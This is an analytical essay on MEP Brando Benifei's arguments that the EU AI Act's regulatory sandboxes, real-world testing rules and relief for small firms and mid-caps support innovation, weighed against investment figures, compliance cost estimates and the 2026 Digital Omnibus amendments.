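# Brando Benifei on regulatory sandboxes, small firms and innovation under the EU AI Act

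## The charge against the AI Act and Benifei's answer in outline

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force in August 2024, and the EU amended it in 2026. Critics have argued since before its adoption that it will hold back European companies. Brando Benifei, one of the two politicians who steered it through the European Parliament, has spent much of the time since then answering them.

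Benifei is an Italian Socialist in his third term as a member of the European Parliament. As co-rapporteurs on the Act, he and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, drafted Parliament's position and negotiated the final text with the member states' governments. *The Parliament Magazine* named Benifei best MEP of the 2019–2024 term for that work, according to his speaker's biography at the Delphi Economic Forum. Since 2024 he has chaired Parliament's delegation for relations with the United States. He also coordinates the Socialist group's work on the trade committee.

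### What the Act requires

The Act regulates AI mainly by what people use it for. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The 2026 amendments added the ninth, a ban on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, which applies from December 2026. The second level covers high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, and AI safety components in transport networks or surgical robots. Systems at the third level have only transparency duties; people must know, for instance, that they are talking to a chatbot. Most AI falls into the lowest level, which carries no comparable obligations. General-purpose models, such as those that power ChatGPT, have separate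 rules.

Most of the argument about innovation concerns the high-risk tier. The provider of a high-risk system, meaning the firm that develops it and sells it under its own name, has to manage its risks throughout its life, check the quality of the training data, keep technical documentation and logs, and design the system so that a human can oversee it. The system must also be accurate and secure enough for its purpose. Before selling it, the provider carries out a conformity assessment to check that it meets these requirements, in most cases without an outside body. Benifei told the consultancy Publyon in 2024 that lawmakers chose self-assessment to limit the bureaucratic burden on businesses. After the sale, the provider must monitor the system and report serious incidents. The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk requirements, so companies have been preparing for them but have not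 yet had to meet them.

National authorities enforce most of the rules on high-risk systems. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance nonprofit, told Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that those powers range from requesting information to imposing fines. The maximum fine under the Act, for a large company that engages in a banned practice, is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

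### The charge: cost, uncertainty and stronger rivals

Emmanuel Macron, the French president, criticised the Act in Toulouse on 11 December 2023, days after negotiators reached a political deal on it. He called it a bad idea, according to Brussels Signal's *EU's AI regulation framework 'not a good idea', Macron says* (2023). Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank, made a more developed case in his 2024 report on European competitiveness, which the Commission had requested. Their complaint combines compliance costs, legal uncertainty and disadvantage against American and Chinese companies. These are separate objections, because a rule can be unclear even if it is cheap to comply with, and a clear but expensive rule might burden all competitors equally.

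Draghi's criticism on cost was aimed at EU digital law as a whole. He counted around 100 technology laws and more than 270 regulators, and used the AI Act as an example of rules that restrict business practices in advance to avert possible harm. In a passage that Collison reproduces in *Draghi on Europe*, Draghi argued that only larger companies, often from outside the EU, can afford to comply, and that young firms may decide not to operate in Europe at all. Lawyers at Freshfields wrote in *AI Continent Action Plan calls for simplification of EU data rules* that many of the Act's duties resemble those companies already have under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and that this duplication adds cost.

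Draghi focused on uncertainty in a follow-up speech in Brussels a year later, published as *Mario Draghi in Brussels* (2025). He granted that the first rules, including the bans, had "landed without major complications", but the high-risk stage worried him, and he wanted the EU to pause it "until we better understand the drawbacks". He also wanted regulators to judge models after release, by their real capabilities and demonstrated risks. The heads of more than 40 European companies, including ASML, Siemens and the French AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause that July. When Draghi spoke, most member states had still not made clear which authority would supervise companies (Kroet and Genovese, *Draghi calls for pause to AI Act to gauge risks*, 2025), so a company preparing for the high-risk rules could not always find out whom to ask about them.

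A study that Parliament itself commissioned gives this complaint some support. In *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025) concluded that the EU's digital laws are each well targeted but together create significant complexity.

Macron expressed the competitive worry most bluntly, saying that Europe was "very far from the Chinese and the Americans" and risked regulating things it no longer produced or invented. He added that British companies would not face the same restrictions. ANSA reported that France, with support from Germany and at first Italy, objected above all to the rules on foundation models, the large models on which products such as ChatGPT are built. Draghi said in a 2025 speech that American organisations had produced 40 large foundation models the previous year, Chinese organisations 15 and European organisations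 3.

### Benifei's reply on the causes of Europe's lag

In the Publyon interview, shortly before the June 2024 European elections, Benifei said that the EU had trailed the United States and China for some time, but that "the AI Act has nothing to do with that". He attributed the lag to the level of investment, research and access to data. He added that the EU could not compete with the US Inflation Reduction Act, an odd example, since that law mainly subsidised clean energy.

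Asked whether the Act would now make matters better or worse, Benifei answered that "it depends on what we do next". He said the EU needed, among other things, more supercomputing power, an industrial policy for AI and a completed capital markets union, the long-running project to let savings and investment move freely between member states. This is more cautious than claiming that regulation helps innovation by itself. He also told Baccini (2024) in *Benifei*, an interview published that March, that new companies would need "a policy of economic support" alongside the rules.

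The history largely supports Benifei's answer. OECD figures reproduced in MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) put total venture capital investment in AI between 2012 and 2024 at $598 billion for the United States, $276 billion for China and $73 billion for the EU. Most of that period had passed before the Act entered into force. Draghi's explanation of the American lead overlaps heavily with Benifei's. According to heise online's *Draghi competition report*, Draghi attributed the lead mainly to the huge US cloud companies, their partnerships with firms such as OpenAI, and the supply of venture capital. Energy matters too. Fortune (2026) reported that electricity in Europe can cost two to three times as much as in the United States, and Draghi put power at up to 40% of a data centre's operating costs. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, said in a speech covered by Euronews'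 *Overcome market fragmentation or miss the AI train, Lagarde warns the EU* (2026) that Europe had already largely missed the first digital revolution.

If Europe was already behind before the Act, something else caused the gap, but the Act could still widen it, as Macron and Draghi feared. Changes in investment since the law arrived are therefore more useful evidence.

Investment figures seem at first to count against Benifei. In 2025 AI companies in the United States attracted $194 billion of venture capital, 75% of the world total, against $15.8 billion, or 6%, for the EU's 27 countries, according to the OECD. The American figure was about twelve times the European one, up from about eight times over 2012–2024. Italy News' *Draghi report questions AI laws in the EU* cites Draghi's 2024 report, which also gave the EU 6% of funding for AI start-ups, with 61% for the United States and 17%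 for China. The two datasets differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the United States pulled further ahead while the EU's share of the total held steady.

Much of the boom's money also went to businesses the Act barely affects. IT infrastructure and hosting companies took $109.3 billion of AI venture capital in 2025, more than any other group, according to the OECD's *AI firms capture 61 percent of global venture capital in 2025* (2026). The Act regulates AI systems and models and does not make data centres harder to build, so it does not explain Europe's shortage of investment in them.

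Britain is a more awkward comparison for Benifei. It kept its own version of the GDPR but has no equivalent of the AI Act, and in 2025 its AI companies raised $13.8 billion, nearly as much as those of the whole EU. From 2012 to 2024 they had raised only a little over half as much as EU companies ($39 billion against $73 billion). This is the kind of pattern one would expect if the Act drove investors away, but it is weak evidence, because a few very large deals can swing a single year and Britain had a strong AI sector long before the EU proposed any rules.

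These numbers are also weak evidence for either side, because the high-risk requirements did not apply in 2025. At most, the figures reflect investors' expectations about the requirements, and they cannot show what compliance will cost. The Centre for European Reform (2024), a think tank, judged that regulatory complexity was probably not the main reason for Europe's poor record in technology investment but was certainly a contributing factor. That still seems about right. On that view, Benifei is correct about the main causes, but his remark that the Act has "nothing to do" with the problem is too absolute if extended from the past to the present.

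Benifei has also tried to distinguish the AI Act from related EU laws. When large foreign companies said that unclear rules were keeping their new products out of Europe, he replied that a dispute over the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the biggest online platforms, had blocked the applications. Alfieri reported the exchange in *European rules an added value also for companies*. This is a fair correction about one law, but it is a weaker answer to Draghi, who complained about the combined burden of all these laws.

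Benifei said the matter would be decided by what the EU did next. By September 2025 it had plans for at least five AI gigafactories, very large computing centres with more than 100,000 advanced chips each. Progress on the single market was slower. Draghi expected the first step towards a "28th regime", one set of rules under which a company could operate and raise money in all member states, to amount to little more than a digital business identity. Lagarde was still warning about fragmented markets in August 2026. The EU has therefore done part of what Benifei called for. Marcelin (2025) cautioned in *Simplifying EU digital laws for competitiveness*, a briefing from Parliament's research service, that simplification alone may not be enough to boost innovation.

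### His reply on foreign rivals

Benifei answers the charge that the Act handicaps European firms against American and Chinese ones by saying that it binds them all. On a podcast that Mukherjee summarised, he said it covers every provider that wants to put a product on the European market. Visiting Washington in September 2025, he told his hosts at RegulatingAI (2025) that the Act "regulates the developers everywhere in the world". This wording is loose, since a company that sells only to Americans has no duties under the Act. He also expects foreign companies to stay in Europe, as they did after the GDPR.

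Legally he is right, and for the most powerful models the rules probably weigh more on foreigners. Draghi's report singled out the extra requirements for general-purpose models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Europe has few developers who would reach that threshold, since it accounts for only 3 of the 58 large models in Draghi's count. Benifei has also questioned who would have benefited from looser rules. Mistral had lobbied for them in the name of new European developers but, he told Baccini, had an agreement with Microsoft at the time. He suggested that "perhaps there were other interests" behind the pressure, but offered no proof.

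The same rules can still affect companies differently depending on their size and where they start. Suppose documenting and assessing a high-risk system costs €100,000. That is 10% of annual revenue for a start-up with sales of €1 million, but 0.001% for a company with sales of €10 billion. Location matters because a new firm in Milan will usually look for its first customers in Europe and so has to deal with the Act from its first sale, while a firm in California can grow at home and deal with the Act later, once it has lawyers and income.

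The GDPR, Benifei's own precedent, shows how this can happen. Like the AI Act, it applies to foreign companies that serve people in Europe. Yet according to research Draghi cited in 2025, it raised the cost of data for EU firms by about 20% compared with their American peers. That figure is not direct evidence about the AI Act, but it does show that formally binding every company is not enough to keep competition even.

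Equal treatment also depends on enforcing the Act against the largest foreign companies. About three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, the Commission sent requests for information to developers of general-purpose models, and Uuk told Jahangir that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were reportedly among them. But Uuk (2026) noted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that by October 2026 the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement. If the AI Office cannot keep up with the biggest developers, a European start-up that complies carefully will bear compliance costs that its larger rivals partly avoid.

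Benifei therefore argues that the Act can help European firms through three mechanisms. Regulatory sandboxes let a company develop and test a new AI system under the supervision of a public authority. Special measures for small firms and start-ups reduce their cost of complying. He argues that common rules across the EU give companies legal certainty and give the public enough trust in AI to use it.

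## Regulatory sandboxes and real-world testing

A regulatory sandbox is the most hands-on help the AI Act offers a company. Regulators supervise the company's work on an AI system for a limited time before the system goes on sale. Separate rules let companies test high-risk systems on real people without joining a sandbox.

### Benifei's statements and the negotiations

Benifei made his strongest claim for sandboxes in *Supporting the development and use of trustworthy AI*, an article for *The European Files* published after the Act entered into force. He wrote that small firms and start-ups have preferential access to sandboxes, where they can experiment "under the guidance of the authorities, without the risk of sanctions". He was replying to the idea that only big companies can cope with the Act's requirements.

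Benifei had already said in December 2023, when negotiators reached a political deal on the Act, that correct implementation would be key and that Parliament would "keep a close eye, to ensure support for new business ideas with sandboxes". The European Parliament's press release *Artificial Intelligence Act*, which quotes him, also promotes real-world testing, but only in Parliament's own summary of the deal. Benifei's quoted remarks do not mention such testing, and neither does his *European Files* article.

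The duty to run a sandbox came from Parliament. The Commission introduced sandboxes in its April 2021 proposal but let each government decide whether to open one, and the Council, which represents the governments, kept them optional in its December 2022 position. A month later, Parliament was working on a draft that required every member state to have at least one, as Mangin reported in *Artificial Intelligence, European Parliament continues its work on high-risk AI systems*. The Council's text also allowed testing outside sandboxes, with rules on consent, while the position Parliament adopted in June 2023 had no equivalent. The final Act both requires sandboxes and allows testing outside them.

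Sandboxes were among the easier subjects in the AI Act negotiations. On 19 September 2023, after two formal rounds of talks, Benifei updated Parliament's internal market committee. Agence Europe's report on that update, *AI Act, European Parliament and EU Council negotiators close in on agreement*, said Parliament and the Council were already nearing a deal on sandboxes. Benifei negotiated for Parliament's position as co-rapporteur, so the mandatory sandbox was not necessarily his own idea.

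### A hiring tool in a sandbox

Suppose a ten-person start-up has built software that ranks job applications, which makes it the provider of a high-risk system. It first applies to the national authority that runs the sandbox. The amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 58* requires the Commission to set the terms of entry in an implementing act, a set of more detailed binding rules, rather than imposing them on authorities directly. Under those terms, the selection criteria must be transparent and fair, and the authority must answer within three months. Entry is free for SMEs, although the authority can recover exceptional costs. The start-up can also apply jointly with an employer that wants to use the tool, which would help it get realistic job applications to test on.

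Once the authority accepts the start-up, the two agree on a sandbox plan that describes the project's objectives, conditions, timetable and methods. If the company wants to try the tool on actual applicants, the same plan covers that trial. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in 2026, introduced this simplification (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026).

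During the tests, the authority helps the company look for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and check whether its remedies work. The tool might, for example, mark down applicants with career breaks and so rank women lower. The company could then change the scoring, retrain the model and test again. Job applications contain personal data, so the data protection authority must also take part. If nobody can find an effective way to reduce a significant risk, the authority running the sandbox can suspend the tests or remove the company.

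Getting data may be harder. Article 59 lets participants reuse personal data collected for another purpose, but only to develop systems that serve a substantial public interest in areas such as health, the environment, transport or public services. A commercial hiring tool would rarely qualify, so the start-up would need another legal basis for training on an employer's old applications. It could use Article 4a, which the Omnibus added, to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, but only where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

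At the end of a company's time in the sandbox, the authority writes an exit report on the activities, results and lessons. On request, it also gives the company written proof of the activities it completed successfully. Under the amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, market surveillance authorities, which police products on sale, must take both documents "positively into account". Notified bodies, the outside organisations that assess some products before sale, must do the same. This is meant to speed up conformity assessment "to a reasonable extent".

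A sandbox exit report does less to speed up conformity assessment for a hiring tool, because the provider carries out the assessment itself rather than waiting for an outside body. The report would still be useful evidence in the company's file and might reassure a cautious customer. The maker of an AI medical device that needs a notified body stands to save more time. The exit report is not a certificate of compliance in either case.

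### How far the protection from sanctions goes

Benifei's phrase is accurate about fines under the AI Act but too broad about everything else. Article 57 bars authorities from fining a participant for breaching the Act if it keeps to the sandbox plan and the terms of participation and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. A start-up that breaches another law during the tests, such as the GDPR, escapes a fine only if the authority responsible for that law was actively involved in supervising the system and gave guidance on how to comply.

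Participants also stay liable for damage to third parties. If the tool unfairly rejects a woman during a live trial and she has a discrimination claim under national law, she can sue the start-up even though the authority supervised the trial. For a company of ten people, a damages award could hurt as much as a fine. The waiver does not apply outside the sandbox, so once the company sells the tool, it faces the same enforcement as everyone else.

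The waiver also matters less for now, because the 2026 amendments postponed most of the duties that a high-risk provider could breach. Its main value may be in making companies willing to talk to regulators, which is a real but more modest benefit than freedom from sanctions. A founder who has found a flaw would normally hesitate to show it to a regulator, for fear of providing evidence for a penalty. Inside the sandbox, she can show it and ask what to do.

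### Testing without a sandbox

The start-up could instead test its tool directly with a willing employer. It would write a real-world testing plan and submit it to the market surveillance authority in the country where the trial will take place. According to *Article 60* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the plan counts as approved if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days, unless national law rules out tacit approval. The company must register the trial in an EU database and must be established in the EU or have a legal representative there. The trial can last up to six months, and the company can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority first.

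The applicants have to give informed consent. Under Article 61, they can refuse or withdraw at any time without giving a reason or being disadvantaged. The company has to tell them how to ask for the tool's decision to be reversed or disregarded, and must date and document their consent and give them a copy. Recital 141, in the Act's preamble, makes an exception for law enforcement where asking for consent would prevent the test.

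Consent is a problem in hiring because someone who badly wants a job may not feel free to refuse, whatever they are promised. The employer would at least need a human reviewer for everyone who refuses, and would have to make sure that refusing doesn't hurt their chances.

If a serious incident occurs, the company must report it and act immediately to reduce the harm, or else suspend the trial. It remains liable for any damage, and Article 60 has no equivalent of the sandbox's waiver of fines. This route is quicker than the sandbox, taking 30 days instead of up to three months, but the company gets less advice and less protection.

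The Omnibus made real-world testing available to more companies. Article 60 originally covered only the sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring. It now also covers high-risk AI in products under a group of EU safety laws that includes the rules on medical devices. A new Article 60a lets member states permit similar trials for products such as cars and aircraft, which fall under a second group of laws, if they first adopt a framework for the trials and notify the Commission. These changes have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*.

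### Delivery up to December 2026

The original Act gave member states until 2 August 2026 to have a sandbox running. A year before that date only Spain had one. The figure comes from a count by the legal scholar Deirdre Ahern, which Marcelin cites in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, another briefing from Parliament's research service. Five other states were setting one up, four had said they intended to, and 16 had not communicated any plans. (These numbers add up to 26, so the summary leaves one state out.)

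The Omnibus moved the deadline back a year, to 2 August 2027. A government can meet it alone, with other states, or by joining an existing sandbox that gives its companies equivalent coverage. Ahern's count is now 16 months old, and more sandboxes may have opened since, though governments are not yet required to have one. Parliament agreed to the delay, which is hard to reconcile with Benifei's promise in 2023 that Parliament would keep a close watch.

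Spain is the best example in his favour. Its sandbox opened in 2025 and admitted 12 high-risk systems. By that December, the Spanish supervisory agency, AESIA, had used the experience to publish compliance guidelines, which companies that never entered the sandbox can also use. The number of systems admitted is not evidence that the participants reached the market faster or spent less on compliance.

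The Commission has also been slow to issue common rules. It published a draft implementing act in December 2025 and took comments until 13 January 2026, according to its notice *Regulatory Sandboxes*. The draft gives SMEs priority and free entry and lets authorities recover costs from larger companies, as Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation* summarises it. It was still a draft on 6 March 2026, when the EDPS (2026), the data protection supervisor for the EU's own institutions, commented on it. In July the Omnibus required the act to cover governance as well, including the role of data protection authorities. Governments that wanted to be ready for the original deadline so had to design sandboxes and recruit staff before they knew the final rules.

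The Omnibus also allows the Commission's AI Office to open a sandbox at EU level, but does not require it to. Based on the original proposal, the law firm CMS expected this sandbox to operate from 2028, but the adopted law sets no date. SMEs and small mid-caps (firms that have recently outgrown SME status) would get priority access, but few could use it because the sandbox is only for systems that the AI Office itself supervises. Those are mainly systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. A start-up that builds its hiring tool on another company's model would normally have to apply to a national sandbox.

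Most recently, on 4 December 2026, the member states agreed a Council recommendation on sandboxes of all kinds. It asks governments to set clear conditions on eligibility, liability, intellectual property and confidentiality, to plan how a tested product will reach the market, and to make cross-border sandboxes easier, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). It also encourages joint guidance on evaluating sandboxes, which would help show whether they work. The Commission had proposed the text only in September. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, saw the proposal as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up and build a shared culture of innovation. The recommendation is not binding, so it cannot make any government open an AI sandbox sooner.

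### Evidence from British finance

Because there is little experience with AI sandboxes, the case for them relies on evidence from finance. Britain's financial regulator opened the first regulatory sandbox in 2016 so that firms could try new products on real customers under supervision. Marcelin cites studies that found sandboxes have reduced legal uncertainty and raised venture investment in financial technology.

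The finding on investment needs care because regulators pick applicants that look innovative and well prepared, and investors favour those firms too. Simply comparing participants with all other firms will therefore exaggerate the sandbox's effect. A fairer comparison is with firms that the regulator admitted later, using data from before they entered. Even then, some of the extra investment may have been diverted from equally good firms outside the sandbox. If investors treat admission as a sign of quality, participants can raise more money while the sector as a whole raises no more than before.

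The lesson carries over to AI only in part. A new financial firm often needs a licence before it can serve customers, and a sandbox gives it a way to start. Most AI providers need no licence and assess themselves, so a sandbox has less of a barrier to remove. A hiring tool may also concern several authorities, so it is harder for any one of them to give a complete answer. The effect on uncertainty should transfer better. An investor cannot easily tell whether a hiring tool complies with the AI Act, and an exit report from a regulator would help, particularly once the high-risk rules apply.

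### Capacity, uneven practice and access

The most serious objection to sandboxes is their small scale. If all 27 member states ran one as large as Spain's first group, they would have room for 324 systems in total. Article 57 requires governments to provide sufficient resources but sets no minimum staff or budget. The World Bank, in a study of financial sandboxes that Marcelin also cites, confirmed their benefits but warned that extra administration and a lack of resources could outweigh them. The best reply is that a sandbox can also help companies it doesn't admit, as Spain's does through its guidelines, provided that authorities publish what they learn. They must publish their annual reports, or summaries of them, online, but an exit report becomes public only if both the company and the authority agree.

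National differences are a related worry. Authorities with more money will be able to give better advice, and Marcelin notes that companies might choose the least strict sandbox. The rule on recognition could make this worse, because participation in one country's sandbox is meant to have the same legal effects throughout the EU. This helps start-ups that want to sell abroad, but it also gives them more reason to look for a lenient authority. Common rules on admission and exit are the obvious remedy, so the slow progress of the implementing act matters.

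The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) objects more broadly that constant experimentation and regulatory learning make the Act less stable. This is partly right, since sandbox results may lead to revisions of the law under Article 57. But for a company inside a sandbox, the rules probably become more predictable, because it gets an answer about its own product instead of waiting for general guidance.

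On paper, Benifei's case is strongest on access for small firms. They enter free, the procedures are supposed to be simple, and the authority should direct them to other help, such as testing facilities and advice on standards and certification. But a founder still has to spend time writing the application, negotiating the plan and answering the authority's questions. Three months is also a long wait for a start-up that may have only a year's money left. And when the company leaves the sandbox, it still has to write its technical documentation and set up a quality management system, like any other provider of a high-risk system.

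## Relief for small firms and start-ups

Help for small firms was on Parliament's agenda before Parliament settled its position on the AI Act. Its special committee on AI, of which Benifei was a member, finished a report in 2022. In *La costruzione dell'AI Act*, an article for the *BioLaw Journal*, Benifei (2025) lists the report's three central aims as ensuring fair conditions for European SMEs in the AI market, reducing Europe's dependence on foreign technology, and banning practices incompatible with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

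Benifei says help for small firms also held Parliament's majority together. Some political groups wanted simpler rules and economic growth, while others wanted explicit bans and strong protection for citizens. The compromise combined stricter duties for high-risk systems with simplified duties for SMEs, guidance for start-ups, and sandboxes. Benifei has an interest in presenting the law as balanced, but small firms did get much of what they asked for. During the negotiations, 60 companies and business associations signed the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *AI Act Open Letter Supporting AI Innovators*. It called for guidance, mandatory sandboxes, a role in standard-setting, and fines adapted to company size, and the final Act contains a version of each.

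### Paperwork, fees and guidance

The ten-person start-up with the hiring tool has to write technical documentation that covers a fixed list of points, including how it developed and tested the system. Article 11 lets an SME present these points in a simplified way, on a form that the Commission has to design and that notified bodies must accept. The Act sets no deadline for the form. The start-up must still cover every point, so the form would save it only drafting time and some worry about how much detail is enough.

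Quality management takes more work. The start-up needs written procedures for matters such as design, testing, data handling and incident reporting, and must state who is responsible for them. Article 63 originally let only microenterprises, which have fewer than ten staff, simplify parts of this system. The Omnibus extended the option to all SMEs that have no partner or linked enterprises. That condition usually excludes a start-up if another company owns a quarter or more of it, though EU rules make exceptions for investors such as venture capital funds. The Commission must write guidelines on which elements firms can simplify, again without a deadline.

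Article 62 covers most of the practical help. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 62*, governments must give SMEs priority in sandboxes, organise training for them, answer their questions and help them take part in writing technical standards. The AI Office has to provide templates and a single information platform. Fees for conformity assessment must fall in proportion to a firm's size and market, but the Act doesn't set the amount. The hiring start-up gains nothing from the lower fees because it assesses its own product and pays none.

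### The cap on fines

Article 99 normally caps a fine at a fixed sum or a percentage of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but for an SME the lower figure applies. Most breaches of the high-risk rules carry a cap of €15 million or 3% of turnover, so an SME with a turnover of €5 million faces at most €150,000. A company with a turnover of €10 billion faces up to €300 million.

Both maximums are 3% of turnover. Under the ordinary rule, the SME's maximum would be €15 million, or three years' sales. The special rule therefore prevents the Act from being far harsher on small firms than on large ones, but it isn't more lenient relative to their size. The exception is a start-up with no sales yet, whose maximum fine would be zero if authorities read the rule literally. They could still order it to withdraw its product, which might do more damage than a fine.

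### Pressure from large suppliers

A start-up that makes a hiring tool will often build it on a model from a much larger company, which can dictate the contract and refuse to explain how the model works. When negotiators reached their deal in December 2023, the European Parliament said its members wanted SMEs to develop AI "without undue pressure from industry giants controlling the value chain". It presented sandboxes and real-world testing as the way to achieve this, though neither gives a start-up more bargaining power over its supplier.

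Parliament's June 2023 position had gone further. Under one of its articles, an SME or start-up would not have been bound by unfair terms that another company had imposed on it in a contract for the supply of components for a high-risk system. Negotiators dropped the article.

A duty to share information survived. Under Article 25, the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model or component must agree in writing what information and technical access the provider needs to comply. If someone else turns a company's AI system into a high-risk one, the company must also cooperate with the new provider. In the 2026 amendments, the European Parliament and Council specified that this cooperation includes sharing technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. They also made breaches of both duties punishable by fines.

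The duty to cooperate is useful, but a large supplier can escape it by stating clearly that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. It could put that sentence in its standard terms, and the start-up would have to find another supplier. The requirement for a written agreement also applies to the start-up, so an authority could fine either side for not having one. Article 25 also doesn't regulate price or liability, where a small customer is likely to have little bargaining power too.

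### How far self-assessment goes

Benifei says companies mostly assess themselves, and this is true for nearly all the sensitive uses listed in the Act, including hiring, exam scoring and credit decisions. The exception is biometrics, such as facial recognition, where a notified body must assess the system unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission.

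The Act treats AI in regulated products as high-risk only if the product itself requires an outside assessment, so outside checks are common in this group. Some product laws let manufacturers avoid these checks by following harmonised standards, but they can do so only if they also follow standards or specifications covering all the Act's high-risk requirements, and those standards are late. Julia Hoxha, who runs the digital health company Zana Technologies, told Hacker, Kilian and Costas for *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (2025) that newer medical device rules had already pushed most AI health products into classes that need assessment by a notified body.

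There may not be enough of these bodies. ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know as the AI Omnibus enters into force* (2026), from a trade association of small developers, said it was unclear whether capacity would catch up before the first high-risk rules apply in December 2027. As a stopgap, the Omnibus lets bodies that already assess products such as medical devices also check the AI in them, if they apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028.

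Even where Benifei is right, the company has to meet all the high-risk requirements, declare that the system complies, and repeat the assessment after any substantial change. It also has no outside expert to confirm that it has understood the rules correctly.

### What compliance might cost

The most repeated estimate is about €29,000 a year for one high-risk system. It comes from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which Renda, Arroyo and colleagues from the think tank CEPS and two consultancies completed for the Commission in April 2021, the month of the original proposal. They broke five planned requirements down into tasks, estimated how long each would take using a cost model from Germany's statistical office, and discussed the results with experts and companies. They assumed a system that cost €170,000 to develop.

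| Requirement | Estimated cost | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 | 9% |
| Documents and record-keeping | €4,390 | 15% |
| Information provision | €3,627 | 12% |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | 27% |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 | 37% |
| Total | €29,277 | 100% |

The total is about 17% of the assumed development cost. Renda and colleagues expected the total for 2025 to be around 36% lower, at roughly €18,700, because companies would do some of this work anyway and would get better at it.

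The €29,277 excludes outside legal advice and a new quality management system, two costs that matter a great deal to a start-up. The study separately estimated that the system would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain.

The cost of the quality system became part of a public dispute in 2021. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, calculated that the law would cost European businesses €31 billion over five years and warned that a small business could pay up to €400,000 in compliance costs for one high-risk product. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) replied that the €31 billion figure came from wrongly applying the 17% to all AI investment, when the study had assumed that only a tenth of systems would be high-risk. It added that a company pays the full cost of a quality system only if it doesn't already have one. According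 to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff had left this cost out of their assessment because they believed most AI companies already had such a system.

CEPS was right about the €31 billion, but the critics had a point about small firms, since a young software company is among the least likely to have a formal quality system. A simple sum of the study's figures puts the hiring start-up's costs at roughly €220,000 to €360,000 in its first year and about €100,000 in each later year, before legal advice. It would avoid a certification cost of €16,800 to €23,000, by the study's estimate, if it assessed itself. On these numbers, self-assessment saves much less than Benifei's emphasis on it suggests, and the simplified quality system could save far more.

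All these figures are more than five years old and predate the final text of the Act. Later estimates often draw on them. Intellera (2022), a consultancy, based its estimate for SMEs on the same study. In August 2026, ACT wrote that compliance for a single high-risk product costs hundreds of thousands of euros, citing Commission impact assessments from the earlier debate. In the 2021 study, costs reach that level only for a firm that needs a new quality system, and the firm could spread much of that cost over later products.

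Nobody can measure the real cost until the high-risk rules apply, so the other evidence is what companies expect. In 2023 the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE ran a trial in which start-ups and SMEs worked through the draft Act. Its report, *Sandboxing the AI Act* (2023), found that participants supported regulation and worried about its cost, but could not yet say how high it would be. Many expected to need more than 12 months to comply once the technical standards were final.

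Hacker and colleagues interviewed companies and civil society groups in September and October 2025 and held a workshop with 15 participants. They found broad support for the Act's aims but also a disproportionate burden on smaller firms, and reported that some companies might avoid high-risk products. A small legal technology company said it now had to build an extra round of compliance and legal review into development. But Maria Zerhusen of Empion, which makes AI for recruitment, called the requirements "by no means unfeasible" and said documentation had always been part of good engineering at her company. The study included only 15 interviews, and the German AI Association helped find participants, so it is better evidence of what problems firms face than of how common they are.

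In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, published in March 2026, the German AI Association said the Act's implementation had imposed disproportionate burdens on start-ups and SMEs. As evidence, it cited the Commission's projection that simplification would save up to €5 billion by 2029. That aggregate forecast gives little indication of what one small company will pay.

### The extension to small mid-caps

Relief that stops at a fixed size can penalise growth. A company with 240 staff and a turnover of €45 million faces a maximum fine of €1.35 million for most high-risk breaches. Under the original Act, if it had hired another 20 people, it would eventually have lost its SME status and its maximum fine would have risen to €15 million.

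The Omnibus softened this jump by extending some of the relief to small mid-caps, which the Commission defines as firms up to three times the size of an SME. The Council of the EU gives the limits as fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. Negotiators on a separate package have provisionally agreed higher limits of 1,000 staff and €200 million in turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU deal to expand small business support to mid-sized firms with broader rules*. The AI Act refers to the Commission's 2025 definition, so the higher limits would not automatically apply under the Act.

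Small mid-caps can now use the simplified documentation form and scale their quality management to their size. The lower fine cap also covers them, except for banned practices, where the higher cap still applies. They don't get the simplified quality system under Article 63. The Omnibus left Article 62 unchanged, so only SMEs get reduced assessment fees and priority in national sandboxes.

Parliament supported the extension as a way to help companies grow. Its two lead committees included it in the position they adopted by 101 votes to 9 in March 2026, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. The co-rapporteurs were Arba Kokalari and Michael McNamara, so Benifei did not lead the work on the extension as he had on the original Act.

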